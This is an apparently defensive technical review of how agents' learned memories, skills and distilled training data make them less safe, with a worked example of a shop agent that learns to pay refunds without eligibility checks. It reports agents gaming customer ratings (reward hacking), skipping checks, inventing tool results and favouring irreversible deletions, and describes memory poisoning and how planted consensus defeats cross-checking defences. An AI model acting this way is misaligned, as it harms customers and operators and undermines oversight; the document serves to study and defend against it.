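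Refining the skills made the agents less safe. On AgentHarm and SafeAgentBench, each of the five models worked through benign tasks while GPT-5.4-nano edited its skills in response to the results. The software accepted an edit only if average performance on benign test tasks rose by at least 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the share of fully completed tasks did not fall. After 100 steps, accuracy had risen by another 9.6 points and the unsafe action rate by another 4.9 points. All ten final skill collections had a higher unsafe action rate than the collections they started from. The acceptance rule is reasonable for usefulness, but it doesn't test whether an edit is safe.

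The models tested are small, and their unsafe action rates were already high without skills. A stronger or better protected model might show a smaller effect. The study also measured whole collections of skills, with three in use at a time, so it does not show how much any single skill contributes. Still, an evidence check and a reading of the skills did not keep them from making agents less safe. Zhang and colleagues also tested a guard that checks each tool call before it runs, which a later section covers with the other overrides.

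### Execute-Distill-Verify

Reading a lesson can still reveal errors in the lesson itself. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, study a failure they call the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error, justifies it in hindsight and stores the justification as advice. In their example, an airline's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries to do so, and the system rejects the payment. The agent then concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and saves a lesson to reorder them and try the certificate again.

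Their remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), divides the work among three models so that the model that made an error is not alone in judging it.

1. Two different models each attempt the task twice, independently. This produces four complete records.
2. A third model, which did not attempt the task, compares the four records with the task rules, the tool descriptions and the feedback from the tools. It picks the best record, putting compliance with the rules ahead of accuracy and accuracy ahead of efficiency, and writes one to three lessons that state when they apply.
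3. The two models from the first step review each lesson separately against the same material. The lesson enters memory only if both approve it.

None of the models sees a correct answer during this process, and nobody reruns the task to try out a lesson.

To measure how often stored lessons repeated and endorsed an error, three people rated lessons from a set of retail customer-service tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The rate was 22% when a single agent reflected on its own work. It was 16% with ReasoningBank, an earlier system that distils lessons from successes and failures. A ReasoningBank variant that compares four attempts by one model reduced the rate to 11%, and EDV reduced it to 5%.

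In a batch of 100 proposed lessons with the proportions that Zhu and colleagues report, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. The vote rejects 18% of the correct lessons and lets through 12% of the wrong ones, which leaves about 66 correct lessons and two or three wrong ones in memory. As a result, 96.5% of the lessons in memory are correct, compared with 80% without a vote.

Using two reviewers helps because they make different mistakes. One reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other approved 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 13% would get past both, which is close to the 12% that did. This is encouraging, because a common worry about such votes is that language models share blind spots. But the result comes from one set of retail lessons, and Zhu and colleagues do not give the number of lessons, so the margin of error is unknown.

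A wrong lesson that passes the audit can do real damage. One experiment tested this on new tasks for which the agent's memory returned a lesson that people had confirmed was a trap. The agent made 60 attempts in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lesson kept | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong lesson removed | 30% | 55% |
| Wrong lesson corrected | 20% | 65% |

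The agent made the same error in 30% of runs even without the lesson, so the lesson doesn't cause every repetition. Correcting the lesson worked better than removing it, presumably because the corrected version warns against a mistake the model tends to make anyway. That is a reason to keep a rejected lesson on file, with a note on why it was rejected.

EDV used 1.85 times as many tokens to build its memory as a single self-reflecting agent. Most of the increase comes from the extra attempts, and the vote adds about 6% to the total. The vote raised success on retail tasks from 87.1% to 88.6%. On tasks the agents had not seen while building the memory, EDV averaged 85.1% across three customer-service domains, compared with 81.1% for the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank and 76.4% with no memory. Adopting EDV for safety does not seem to reduce performance.

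EDV would have had a good chance of catching the refund rule, because its reviewers see company policy and the policy requires an eligibility check. But they might also have rejected the lesson the shop most needs, such as "run the eligibility check even when the customer is angry", because they are instructed to discard anything that the policy already covers or that belongs to "common sense or general professional ethics". A memory built this way could contain many methods for completing tasks and few reminders of when to stop. The instructions also include no question about harmful requests, so the skills in the November study could probably have passed.

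### Trust notes in TAME

*TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead stores every lesson in memory with a warning attached. After each task, one language model extracts lessons and another writes a *trust note* of one to three sentences on any concerns it finds about truthfulness, robustness, safety, privacy or fairness. When the agent later retrieves a lesson, it also sees the note.

The system also keeps a usefulness score for each lesson and updates it whenever the agent uses the lesson:

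new score = old score + 0.2 × c × (r − old score)

Here r is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and c is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the lesson contributed to that result. New lessons start with a score of 0.5. When several stored lessons are similar enough to the current task, the agent receives the highest-scoring ones.

The formula does not include the trust note. If the refund agent used this system and counted five-star ratings as successes, with a contribution of 0.8 each time, the refund rule would rise from 0.5 to 0.58 after one chat and to 0.91 after ten. It would then rank near the top of the agent's memory with a caution attached, which the model might or might not follow.

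In these tests, TAME ended with higher trustworthiness scores than ReasoningBank alone, but lower scores than ReasoningBank with an external safety filter. Cheng and colleagues define the score as the share of test items on which the agent behaves acceptably across the five dimensions. After GPT-5.2 had learned from 500 tool-use tasks, its score fell from 76.2% to 72.8% with TAME and from 75.8% to 58.1% with ReasoningBank. With the external filter added to ReasoningBank, the score was 73.5% both before and after learning, slightly above TAME's final score. On coding tasks with Qwen3-32B, the final scores were 52.2% for TAME, 39.5% for ReasoningBank and 76.9% with the external filter.

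The notes themselves seem to contribute little. In a test on science questions with GPT-5.2, removing them lowered the trustworthiness score from 80.9% to 80.2% after one set of questions and left it at 80.7% after the next. Nobody ran the same test on tool use, where TAME's lead over ReasoningBank was much larger, so the notes may matter more there.

To check the automatic judgments, ten people reviewed 50 runs and the lesson summaries made from them, and on average found 91.7% of the cases accurate. An error rate of about 8% is tolerable for a warning label, but it would be high for the only check before the agent uses a lesson, especially if the errors cluster in one kind of request.

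### When the lesson goes into weights

Operators can also use the records of one agent (the teacher) to train another model (the student), which is often smaller and costs less to run. The usual precaution is to filter out records that contain unsafe actions. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether this is enough to keep the student from picking up unsafe behavior.

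The experimenters first trained a teacher to delete things, using 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as reading files and generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a deletion tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words like "remove", "purge" and "clean". The student trained only on the remaining plans. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or choose a reversible step like archiving it.

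Two controls separate the effect of the teacher's habit from the general effects of such training. One student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and another from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with every deletion replaced by its reversible counterpart. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as both teacher and student.

| Model | Chose a destructive action first, in a written plan | Chose a destructive action first, with working tools | Runs that ended with something destroyed |
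|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The first column overstates the effect because training on short plans teaches a model to commit to an action at once, which raised the rate in the controls too. With working tools, the agents could investigate a problem before acting, and the rate in both controls fell almost to the level of the untrained model. The deletion-prone teacher's student stayed 20 points above the reversible-action control.

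Three students trained in the same way with different random seeds chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of their written plans. An operator who trained and tested only one student might have seen the 8.8% rate and concluded that the problem was minor.

Having another language model check the filtered plans for any hint of deletion did not help. In a trial, the model had correctly flagged all five destructive examples and passed all three harmless ones. It removed one of the 1,200 plans, which did contain a deletion call that the word filter had missed. Students trained on the remaining data chose a destructive action first in 41.8% of plans on average, which was higher than before but well within the variation between seeds.

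Nobody knows how the habit passes from teacher to student. The filter itself may contribute. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans, depending on the seed, and hardly any of the controls' plans, so the set of tasks that survive carries information about the teacher even though each surviving plan is harmless. But the habit also passed to models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data, so heavy filtering cannot be necessary. Dang and colleagues also suggest that training moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's, and that similar weights may produce similar habits whether or not the text expresses them.

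This result has limits. Dang and colleagues gave the teacher a much stronger habit than most production agents are likely to have. When they trained a teacher to delete only on a trigger phrase, its students did not inherit the behaviour, although that teacher's habit was also weaker. They also tested a related habit, granting everyone full access to files, on a more realistic benchmark of command-line tasks. The student did this first in 2 of 26 tasks, which they say could be noise.

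An audit that looks only at the data is still hard to defend. Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the habit, because the students also did about as well as the original model on general knowledge and mathematics. Tests built around explicit prohibitions would not have revealed it either, because students deleted something in 0% to 3% of runs in nearly every setting when a task plainly forbade deletion. The habit appeared when the instructions left the choice open. Dang and colleagues conclude that operators should test both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks. For the shop, removing every refund chat from the training data might not stop a new model from learning to skip checks, though no experiment has tested that particular habit.

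### An admission procedure

These findings suggest a five-step procedure. Some steps have much better evidence than others, and no published test covers the whole sequence.

1. Attach the evidence. Each proposed lesson carries links to the task records behind it, the name of whoever judged the outcomes, the model in use at the time, and a statement of when the lesson applies and when it does not. Chalef and colleagues have most of this in a product. That it makes lessons safer is an inference, since their benchmarks measure whether skills help agents finish tasks.
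2. Get independent reviews. At least two models that differ from the one that wrote the lesson check it against the records and the rules, and one objection is enough to reject it. Measurements support this step for factual and procedural errors. In the EDV tests it stopped 88% of wrong lessons and also cost 18% of the correct ones.
3. Run paired tests. The operator runs the agent with and without the lesson on benign requests, harmful requests and requests where the right action is unclear, and counts unsafe actions as well as completed harm. There is good evidence that such tests find problems that a reading misses. Using them as a gate for single lessons is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues compared whole collections of skills.
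4. Allow trial use. The agent applies the lesson to a small share of its work, with no power to take irreversible steps alone, while somebody checks the results against a measure other than the one that produced the lesson. The evidence here is indirect. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes gates based on later usefulness as cheap and realistic, but warns that they may admit harmful skills before enough evidence accumulates. For that reason the trial should follow the paired tests and not replace them.
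5. Set an expiry date. After a fixed period, or when the model, tools or policy change, the lesson goes back through the earlier steps or drops out of use. This is an inference. Zhu and colleagues list outdated lessons as an open problem, and none of the experiments described here tested an expiry rule.

An edited lesson should be audited as a new one, because in the November study repeated edits that each improved performance on benign tasks together increased unsafe behaviour. When a lesson will be trained into weights, steps 1 and 2 still apply to the training data, but passing them does not show that the trained model is safe. The paired tests then have to be run on the trained model, preferably on several students trained from different seeds, since one may be unrepresentative.

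At the shop, step 1 would have shown that none of the three chats behind the refund rule contains a completed eligibility check. If the reviewers missed that, the paired tests should expose the problem, provided that someone writes requests closely related to the rule, such as a refund for a kettle delivered 50 days ago, a second refund for the same toaster, or a question about someone else's order.

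If an agent takes no unsafe action in 30 independent runs, its true rate of unsafe actions could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs, which is too many for every note an agent writes. An operator could accept a lesson about a courier's tracking format after a review, but should run the full set of tests on anything that touches payments, deletion or customer data.

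Strict gates will reject some good lessons. This usually does less harm than accepting a bad one, because the agent can propose a rejected lesson again when more evidence comes in, whereas a bad lesson can spread as the refund rule did.

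## Finding the learned item that changed the behaviour

Some harmful lessons will get past any audit, and the operator then has to notice that the agent has changed. At the shop, a weekly count of refunds paid without a completed eligibility check would reveal the change, if the shop has a figure from release day to compare it with. Star ratings will not reveal it, because improper refunds raise them. Complaints and spot checks also reveal drift, but usually after the damage is done.

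### Harm from ordinary accumulation

An agent can become less safe even when no one has attacked it and all its past tasks were harmless. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this misevolution. In one experiment, SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and built a memory of strategies distilled from its attempts. The experimenters then gave it 160 requests to write malicious code, first without the memory and then with it. Without the memory, the agent refused 159 requests (99.4%) and one attack succeeded (0.6%). With the memory, it refused 87 (54.4%) and 33 attacks succeeded (20.6%). The remaining 40 requests were counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks.

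The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in memory. The second prompt told the agent that it could use its past strategies to help complete the task, and that sentence may account for some of the drop.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases involving ordinary requests in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a new request and six past interactions, three successful and three failed, in which a shortcut had tended to earn good feedback. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without these memories, but the average unsafe rate with them was 71.8%. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, since the agent pursues the score at the expense of the people it serves. However, the service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score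 of at least 90, and the researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such a lopsided record arises.

A third experiment showed that a harmful memory can arise by itself. A service agent on Qwen2.5-72B built its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, and the experimenters gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its unsafe rate stayed stable until round 60 and then jumped. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The curve is coarse because each test had only ten requests, but the events in the logs almost exactly match those of the refund agent.

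Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models with memories made only from harmless tasks. With a fixed memory of past workflows, the attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. It rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points on BrowserART (100 harmful tasks in a web browser), 7.7 on dangerous household tasks, and 3.4 on the web tasks of Agent-SafetyBench. On BrowserART, GPT-4o went from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17% to 23%.

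Their proposed mechanism is execution bias. Records of completed tasks teach an agent how to proceed and rarely when to stop, so they push it towards acting. Three pieces of evidence support this:

- In a separate run where GPT-4o's memory grew as it worked, its rate on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51%. When the experimenters replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, it was 38%, so a longer prompt does not explain the rise.
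- Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, although each memory was harmless.
- Three people examined cases that had turned from safe to unsafe. They attributed most of them to action steps in the memories, either generic ones or ones that are dangerous only in some settings.

The same reviewers attributed 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, to the memory having corrected the format of the agent's output, which let the agent finish a task it had previously failed. In these cases the agent had become more competent, not less cautious, much as in the study of benign skills described earlier.

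Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), repeats the 40-case experiment with 11 newer models. The table averages the report's published unsafe rates for these models.

| Scenario | Without memory | With memory | Range with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 0–100% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 0–100% |
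| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 0–100% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 0–60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an unsafe rate of zero in every cell, while the other ten models reached 90% or 100% in service. This is only a partial replication, because the laboratory and several of the researchers are the same as in the 2025 study. The sales figures differ from the earlier ones. Ten of the 11 models behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of sales cases even without memory, so anyone who tested them only with memory on would have attributed too much of the unsafe behaviour to memory.

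All three studies show that memory can make an agent less safe while its weights stay fixed, but the timing differs. Zhao and colleagues saw attack success rise in the first steps and then level off without falling back. In a longer run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, it rose only slightly, from about 52% to just over 55%. The service agent was stable for 50 rounds and then changed abruptly. The difference probably reflects two kinds of harm. Execution bias builds up from many harmless records, so no single record is responsible. A refund habit can start with one well-rated chat, which an investigator has a reasonable chance of finding.

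### Testing one layer at a time

Diagnosis starts with a request that went wrong. The operator recreates its conditions in a sandbox, with the same model, instructions, tools and memory snapshot, but with a simulated payment system so that no money moves. The operator then runs the request many times, changing one layer at a time.

Suppose the shop notices its problem only after the agent has made the quick_refund skill. The shop runs a request from a customer whose kettle arrived 50 days ago 40 times in each condition. All the counts are invented.

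| Change to the live agent | Runs with an unchecked refund, of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| All memory, playbook entries and skills off | 1 |
| Instructions from release day | 29 |
| Previous version of the eligibility tool | 31 |
| Previous version of the model | 28 |

Switching off the memory is the only change that makes a clear difference. The shop should also test the reverse by loading the current memory into the agent as it was on release day. If that agent pays unchecked refunds in 27 of 40 runs, the memory is enough to cause the fault. If it pays almost none, the fault also depends on something that has changed since release, such as a new model that follows old notes more literally.

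If the fault persists with the memory off and disappears with the old instructions, the cause is the prompt. If it disappears only with an earlier checkpoint, the cause is probably in the weights, although a shop that rents its model may no longer have access to the earlier version. To test the tools, the operator can feed the agent responses recorded on a day when everything worked. A tool that now returns "eligible" whenever it fails would produce the same refunds even if the agent had learned nothing.

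The list of layers to check has to include every place where the agent keeps what it has learned. Shao and colleagues also tested tools that agents write for themselves and reuse. Across eight models, 65.5% of the later, security-sensitive tasks ended unsafely, sometimes because the tool was flawed and sometimes because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In another test, software rearranged an agent's workflow to improve its coding, and the agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looks harmless, since it only made three attempts and combined them. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, kept what it learned in six forms, including log files, edits to Python code and changes to its own core instructions. Switching off the memory feature in such an agent may therefore leave much of what it learned in place.

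### From the layer to the entry

Now that the shop knows the cause is in memory, it lists everything the agent retrieved in the failing runs. It should make the same list for successful runs, because an entry that appears in every failing run may simply appear in every run. The software must therefore log what it retrieves. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a memory system that goes further, storing each memory with usage statistics, a confidence value, the verdict on the original task and links to conflicting records. This data would help an investigator, though the paper's tests measured how well agents completed tasks.

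*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests a single entry by restoring the agent to the moment just before it would read the entry, then running it once with the original text and once with a neutral version that keeps the topic and structure but gives no directions. Everything else stays the same, and repeating the pair allows for randomness. The method scores harm and task completion separately, and counts an unclear outcome as unknown rather than safe. *ExpGuard* uses these comparisons to train a model that predicts which entries are risky, but they work equally well for diagnosis. Neutral text is used instead of deletion here because, after a deletion, the search may return another entry in its place, which would change two things at once.

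At the shop, three entries appear in nearly all the failing runs and few of the good ones. The shop neutralises them one at a time, then in groups.

| Entry neutralised | Runs with an unchecked refund, of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Playbook rule | 24 |
| quick_refund skill | 26 |
| Weekly summary | 29 |
| Rule and skill | 3 |
| Rule, skill and summary | 1 |

The rule and the skill are each enough to cause the fault, so it persists until both are removed. Removing one entry at a time gives no convincing change, since even the drop from 30 to 24 could easily be chance with 40 runs. An investigator who stopped there would conclude that none of the three entries causes the fault.

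A fault can also depend on two notes acting together. Suppose another agent at the shop has two sensible notes. One is to offer a refund in the first reply, which the agent does after checking eligibility. The other, learned from a slow parcel tracker, is to go on to the next step if a tool does not answer within ten seconds. When the eligibility tool is slow, the agent with both notes pays an unchecked refund in 26 of 40 runs. With only the refund note it does so in two runs, and with only the timeout note in one. Neutralising either note nearly eliminates the fault, so an investigator could blame whichever they tested first. The timeout note is the better one to correct, because it could make the agent skip other checks too. To reproduce the fault in the sandbox, the shop would have to make the eligibility tool slow.

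Testing every combination of entries soon becomes impractical, because six entries have 64 combinations and 20 have more than a million. Neutralising half of the entries at a time finds a single faulty entry among 20 in about five rounds, but fails when each half contains an entry that can cause the fault by itself. In that case, the operator can start with an empty memory and add entries until the fault appears. If the fault grows slightly with every addition, the cause may be execution bias, and retrieving fewer entries makes more sense than looking for a single faulty one.

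The entry may also be missing from the failing run. Chen and colleagues point out that a lesson can act through files, so the agent need not read it when the failure becomes visible. For example, the refund rule might have led the agent to mark an order as "eligibility confirmed" last week. Today a different session reads the mark and pays the refund. The rule isn't in that session's list of retrieved memories, so the investigator has to find out which session wrote the mark and what that session had read.

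### Dating the cause

An agent may have learned a habit long before the first bad refund. A lesson can stay unused until a suitable request arrives, and a *planted memory*, one inserted by an attacker, may do nothing for months. *A-MemGuard*, a conference paper on defending agent memory, explains that such a record causes harm only in a particular context, so it looks harmless when read alone. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), planting the memory looks like a normal write, its later use looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. A search limited to the week of the symptom could therefore miss the cause.

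Saved versions offer a better way to date it. The operator runs the failing request against the memory as it stood halfway through its history, then repeats the test in the earlier half if the fault appears, or the later half if it doesn't. With 400 versions, this takes about nine rounds. At the shop it would lead to write 61, the playbook rule, because version 60 handles the kettle correctly and version 61 does not. The method assumes that the fault persists once it appears. It also finds only one event: the later entry if two are needed to cause the fault, or the earlier one if either is enough. The search would miss the quick_refund skill, which the agent made weeks after write 61.

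Links to earlier records lead from write 61 back through the weekly summary to the three original chats. As part of removal, the shop can then follow the links forward to whatever else came from those chats. If nobody recorded the links, reading the entries may not be enough. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that an agent's summary of planted text is a genuine summary, so its content does not distinguish it from a summary of harmless text.

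### Cross-checking memories with A-MemGuard

Some software looks for suspicious entries automatically. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the agent compares related memories before it acts. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the software derives a separate line of reasoning from each retrieved memory, scores how far each line departs from the rest, and filters out the memories behind the outliers. It also turns each detected failure into a lesson, keeps the lessons in a second store, and consults them before later actions. This is meant to break the cycle in which an agent saves a bad result as a precedent and becomes easier to mislead the next time.

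Wei and colleagues report that the system cut attack success rates by over 95% on several benchmarks, with little loss of normal performance. The figure comes from their own tests and applies to planted records, not to lessons that an agent distilled badly itself.

The method depends on most of the retrieved memories being sound. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), it works against a small number of planted entries but fails when an attacker adds so many consistent ones that they become the consensus. It also can't check a memory that is retrieved alone, because there is nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories, includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check in that case and does not count the record as safe.

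The refund rule would probably survive this kind of check, because after some weeks almost everything the agent retrieves about refunds favours paying at once. A lone memory that recommends checking eligibility would be the outlier, and the software might filter out the only correct entry. This follows from how the method works, though no published test seems to cover it. So cross-checking is more useful against a few foreign entries than against a habit the agent has built up over time.

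### Shared memory banks

Several agents often share one memory bank so that each can use what the others learn. A bad lesson then spreads without anyone copying it. Lin and colleagues cite research on how contamination can occur between users of agents with shared state without an attacker.

Liu and colleagues showed that learned text can carry over between models. OpenClaw agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could edit the file that holds their core instructions. The experimenters took the edited file from one agent, which ran on MiniMax-M2.1, and gave it to agents on four models, including MiniMax-M2.1 itself. They then tested these agents with 30 attacks that hide instructions in web pages. The attack success rate fell for all four models, from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B and from 23% to 13% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Much of the discussion on Moltbook concerned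 security, which may be why the file helped. A file from a less cautious forum could just as easily have made the agents more vulnerable.

If 12 agents share the playbook, the shop needs a list of every session in which any of them read write 61. It also has to look for private copies, since an agent that read the rule may have written its own version in a local file or made its own skill. The number of agents that support a lesson is weak evidence that it is true. In this case, all 12 agents got the refund rule from one angry customer and a tool that timed out, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

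Sharing does help diagnosis in one way, because an agent doing the same job without access to the bank can serve as a comparison. If its refund rate stays flat while the rates of the other 12 agents drift together, the shared memory is the first thing to suspect.

### Testing throughout the agent's life

Zhao and colleagues tested every 10 or 20 steps and saw most of the harm early, which suggests repeating safety tests often in the first days after release. Testing needs to continue even if the early tests find no harm, because the service agent did not collapse until round 60. It makes sense to schedule tests by the number of writes to memory, since a busy agent may learn more in a day than a quiet one does in a month. It also makes sense to add a test after any change of model, instructions or tools.

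The number of test requests matters here as much as it does when testing a new lesson. If an agent behaves unsafely on 5% of relevant requests, a test with ten independent requests will miss the problem about 60% of the time. Running each request with the memory on and off separates the effect of learning from faults the agent already had, such as those in the sales cases.

The set should include harmless requests too, because agents can become too cautious. When Zhao and colleagues added records of refused harmful tasks to the memory, attack success rose much less, but the agents also completed noticeably fewer legitimate tasks, which an operator tracking only harmful requests would have missed.

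Each test should run on a copy of the memory that the agent cannot write back to the live store. Otherwise the agent may save the test requests as experience, and later rounds will measure how well it remembers the test. A fixed core of requests keeps the results comparable over time, but the operator also has to add new requests based on what the agent has recently learned.

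## Overriding learned behaviour while the cause is still in place

Tracing a fault can take days, and customers keep writing to the agent in the meantime. The operator first has to limit the damage. If the agent stays in service, the operator then needs an override that keeps working until somebody repairs the memory.

### Containing the fault

The most urgent step is to narrow the agent's permissions, because a payment is harder to reverse than anything in memory. The shop could let the agent look up orders and prepare refunds, but have an employee approve each payment. Customers with valid claims would then have to wait, perhaps overnight. If the diagnosis already shows which requests the agent handles wrongly, the shop can require approval only for those, so fewer customers wait.

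The operator should also stop new writes to memory. Otherwise new five-star chats will keep strengthening the rule while someone looks for it. During the freeze, the agent remembers nothing new between sessions, so a customer who explained a delivery problem on Monday has to explain it again on Tuesday. The software can still save chats to a log that the agent can't read, for the shop to distil after the repair.

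Some products make a freeze easier than others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes notes for itself by default, but Anthropic documents a setting that turns this off. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the data is stored on the developer's own infrastructure, so the developer can make it read-only. According to i-SCOOP, archiving a memory store for Anthropic's hosted agents makes it read-only and keeps it out of new sessions, but archiving cannot be undone. An operator who expects to need the store again would need to copy it first.

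A write freeze leaves the existing rule in force, so the operator also has to keep the suspect items from reaching the agent. Hiding them is better than deleting them at this stage, because the diagnosis may be wrong. In a store with version histories, such as Anthropic's, a developer can blank a record and restore it later. While the items are hidden, users lose whatever was sound in them. The operator can also easily hide too little. In Claude Code, the start of an index file loads with every session, and the agent opens more detailed notes when it needs them, so the agent can still open a note after its line is deleted from the index.

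Running the agent without memory avoids having to guess which items are at fault, but the agent may solve fewer tasks. As a rough indication, Shao and colleagues' coding agent solved 60% of 50 software problems with its memory and 46% without it, a difference of seven problems.

An agent without memory is also only as safe as its model. In one of their tests, 53.1% of attacks asking for malicious code succeeded against Qwen2.5-72B before it had memory, and 75.0% succeeded once it did. In another, they disabled the tools that 30 tasks required, and GPT-4.1 invented a result in 60% of cases without memory and 70% with it. The refund habit began with a tool that timed out, and the shop's agent may handle the next timeout badly even without memory.

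### Telling the agent to forget

The simplest override is an instruction to forget the item. Yao and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, in sessions where the model had already read a fact and used it in its answers, summaries or plans. After telling the agent to forget the fact, they gave it an ordinary task, such as booking an appointment near the user's home. The agent's output revealed the fact in 38% of sessions on one benchmark, 72% on a second and none on a third, compared with 86%, 100% and 97% without the instruction.

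The instruction seems to help a good deal on these figures, but agents in the same state still revealed the fact when Yao and colleagues tested them more widely. They used six probes: the ordinary task, a direct question about the fact, a prompt to reason aloud, a question about what the agent had instructions to forget, a request to list what it knew, and the start of a sentence to complete. At least one probe brought out the fact in every session on all three benchmarks, with 30 sessions each. The question about what to forget was enough by itself in 87% to 100% of sessions. The score on the third benchmark was perfect because the ordinary task never called for the fact.

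An instruction to forget something usually has to name it, which adds another copy to the context. The agent can also act on an item without mentioning it. In another test, a user ruled out one of two similar providers and later withdrew the preference. Even after being told to forget it, the agent avoided that provider every time, compared with 32% of the time for an agent that had never seen the preference. The first agent never gave the old preference as a reason, so a search of its replies would not have revealed the preference's influence.

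A larger model might follow such an instruction more reliably, but these tests can't show whether it would. The preference test is still the more worrying one for the shop, because the refund rule is a habit rather than a secret, and an agent can follow it without quoting it.

### Treating memories as reference

Shao and colleagues left the memories in place but told the agent they were "for reference only" and it had to decide independently. They also added warnings suited to the task, such as a reminder about safety for coding tasks.

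| Measure | No memory | Memory | Memory with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Requests for malicious code that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe replies in the sales, service, medical and finance cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Software problems solved | 46.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The prompt restored a little over a quarter of the lost refusals without measurably reducing coding performance, although a test with 50 problems could miss a small drop. This is a good result for something that takes a minute to add, but an agent that behaves unsafely in half of these cases is not fit to serve customers. Shao and colleagues say that the prompt treats the symptoms.

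They had even less success with the rearranged coding workflow described earlier. A safety reminder at the step that combines its three attempts reduced the attack success rate from 83.1% to 77.5%, still above the 54.4% measured before the rearrangement.

Instructions worked much better in a different test, in which agents turned outside code projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of projects containing malicious code. It refused 69.0% when the prompt told it to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones. Instructions may have worked better here because they gave the model something new to look for and the context held no record of past successes that favoured accepting the code, but no experiment has isolated these factors.

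### Why an instruction can lose to learned text

Both kinds of instruction work only if the model gives them more weight than the learned text in the same context. Zhao and colleagues tried to measure these weights with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a prompt contributes to the output. For attention head h in layer l, the score is

IG_{h,l} = A_{h,l}ᵀ ⊙ |∂L/∂A_{h,l}|

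Here A is the attention matrix, which records how strongly each token attends to the others, and L is the model's prediction loss. The second factor measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in attention, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Summing the scores over the output and averaging them over the tokens in one part of the prompt gives that part's contribution.

In Qwen3-32B, retrieved experience contributed strongly in every layer, and slightly more in the deeper ones. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with extra system instructions of the same length, those instructions contributed less as depth increased. They conclude that retrieved experience can override safety instructions. This fits the rise in successful attacks they measured, but the extra instructions only added descriptive detail, so the comparison doesn't show how well a firm prohibition would have worked.

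### Checking each action before it runs

An outside guard can check a proposed action regardless of the text that led the agent to propose it. Zhang and colleagues tested such a guard on agents with the benign skills described earlier. The guard was a language model that received the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full details of the proposed tool call, and a description of the tool and its effects. It was not given the skills or the agent's reasoning. It then allowed or blocked the call. A block ended the run, and the software treated a crash, timeout or invalid answer from the guard as a block.

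| Benchmark and measure | No skills | No skills, guard | Skills | Skills, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench, accuracy | 62.2% | 62.2% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| SafeAgentBench, unsafe action rate | 71.3% | 38.7% | 86.7% | 44.0% |
| AgentHarm, accuracy | 69.2% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| AgentHarm, unsafe action rate | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.7% | 6.9% |
| LPS-Bench, accuracy | 50.8% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 52.3% |
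| LPS-Bench, unsafe action rate | 53.8% | 16.9% | 66.2% | 20.0% |

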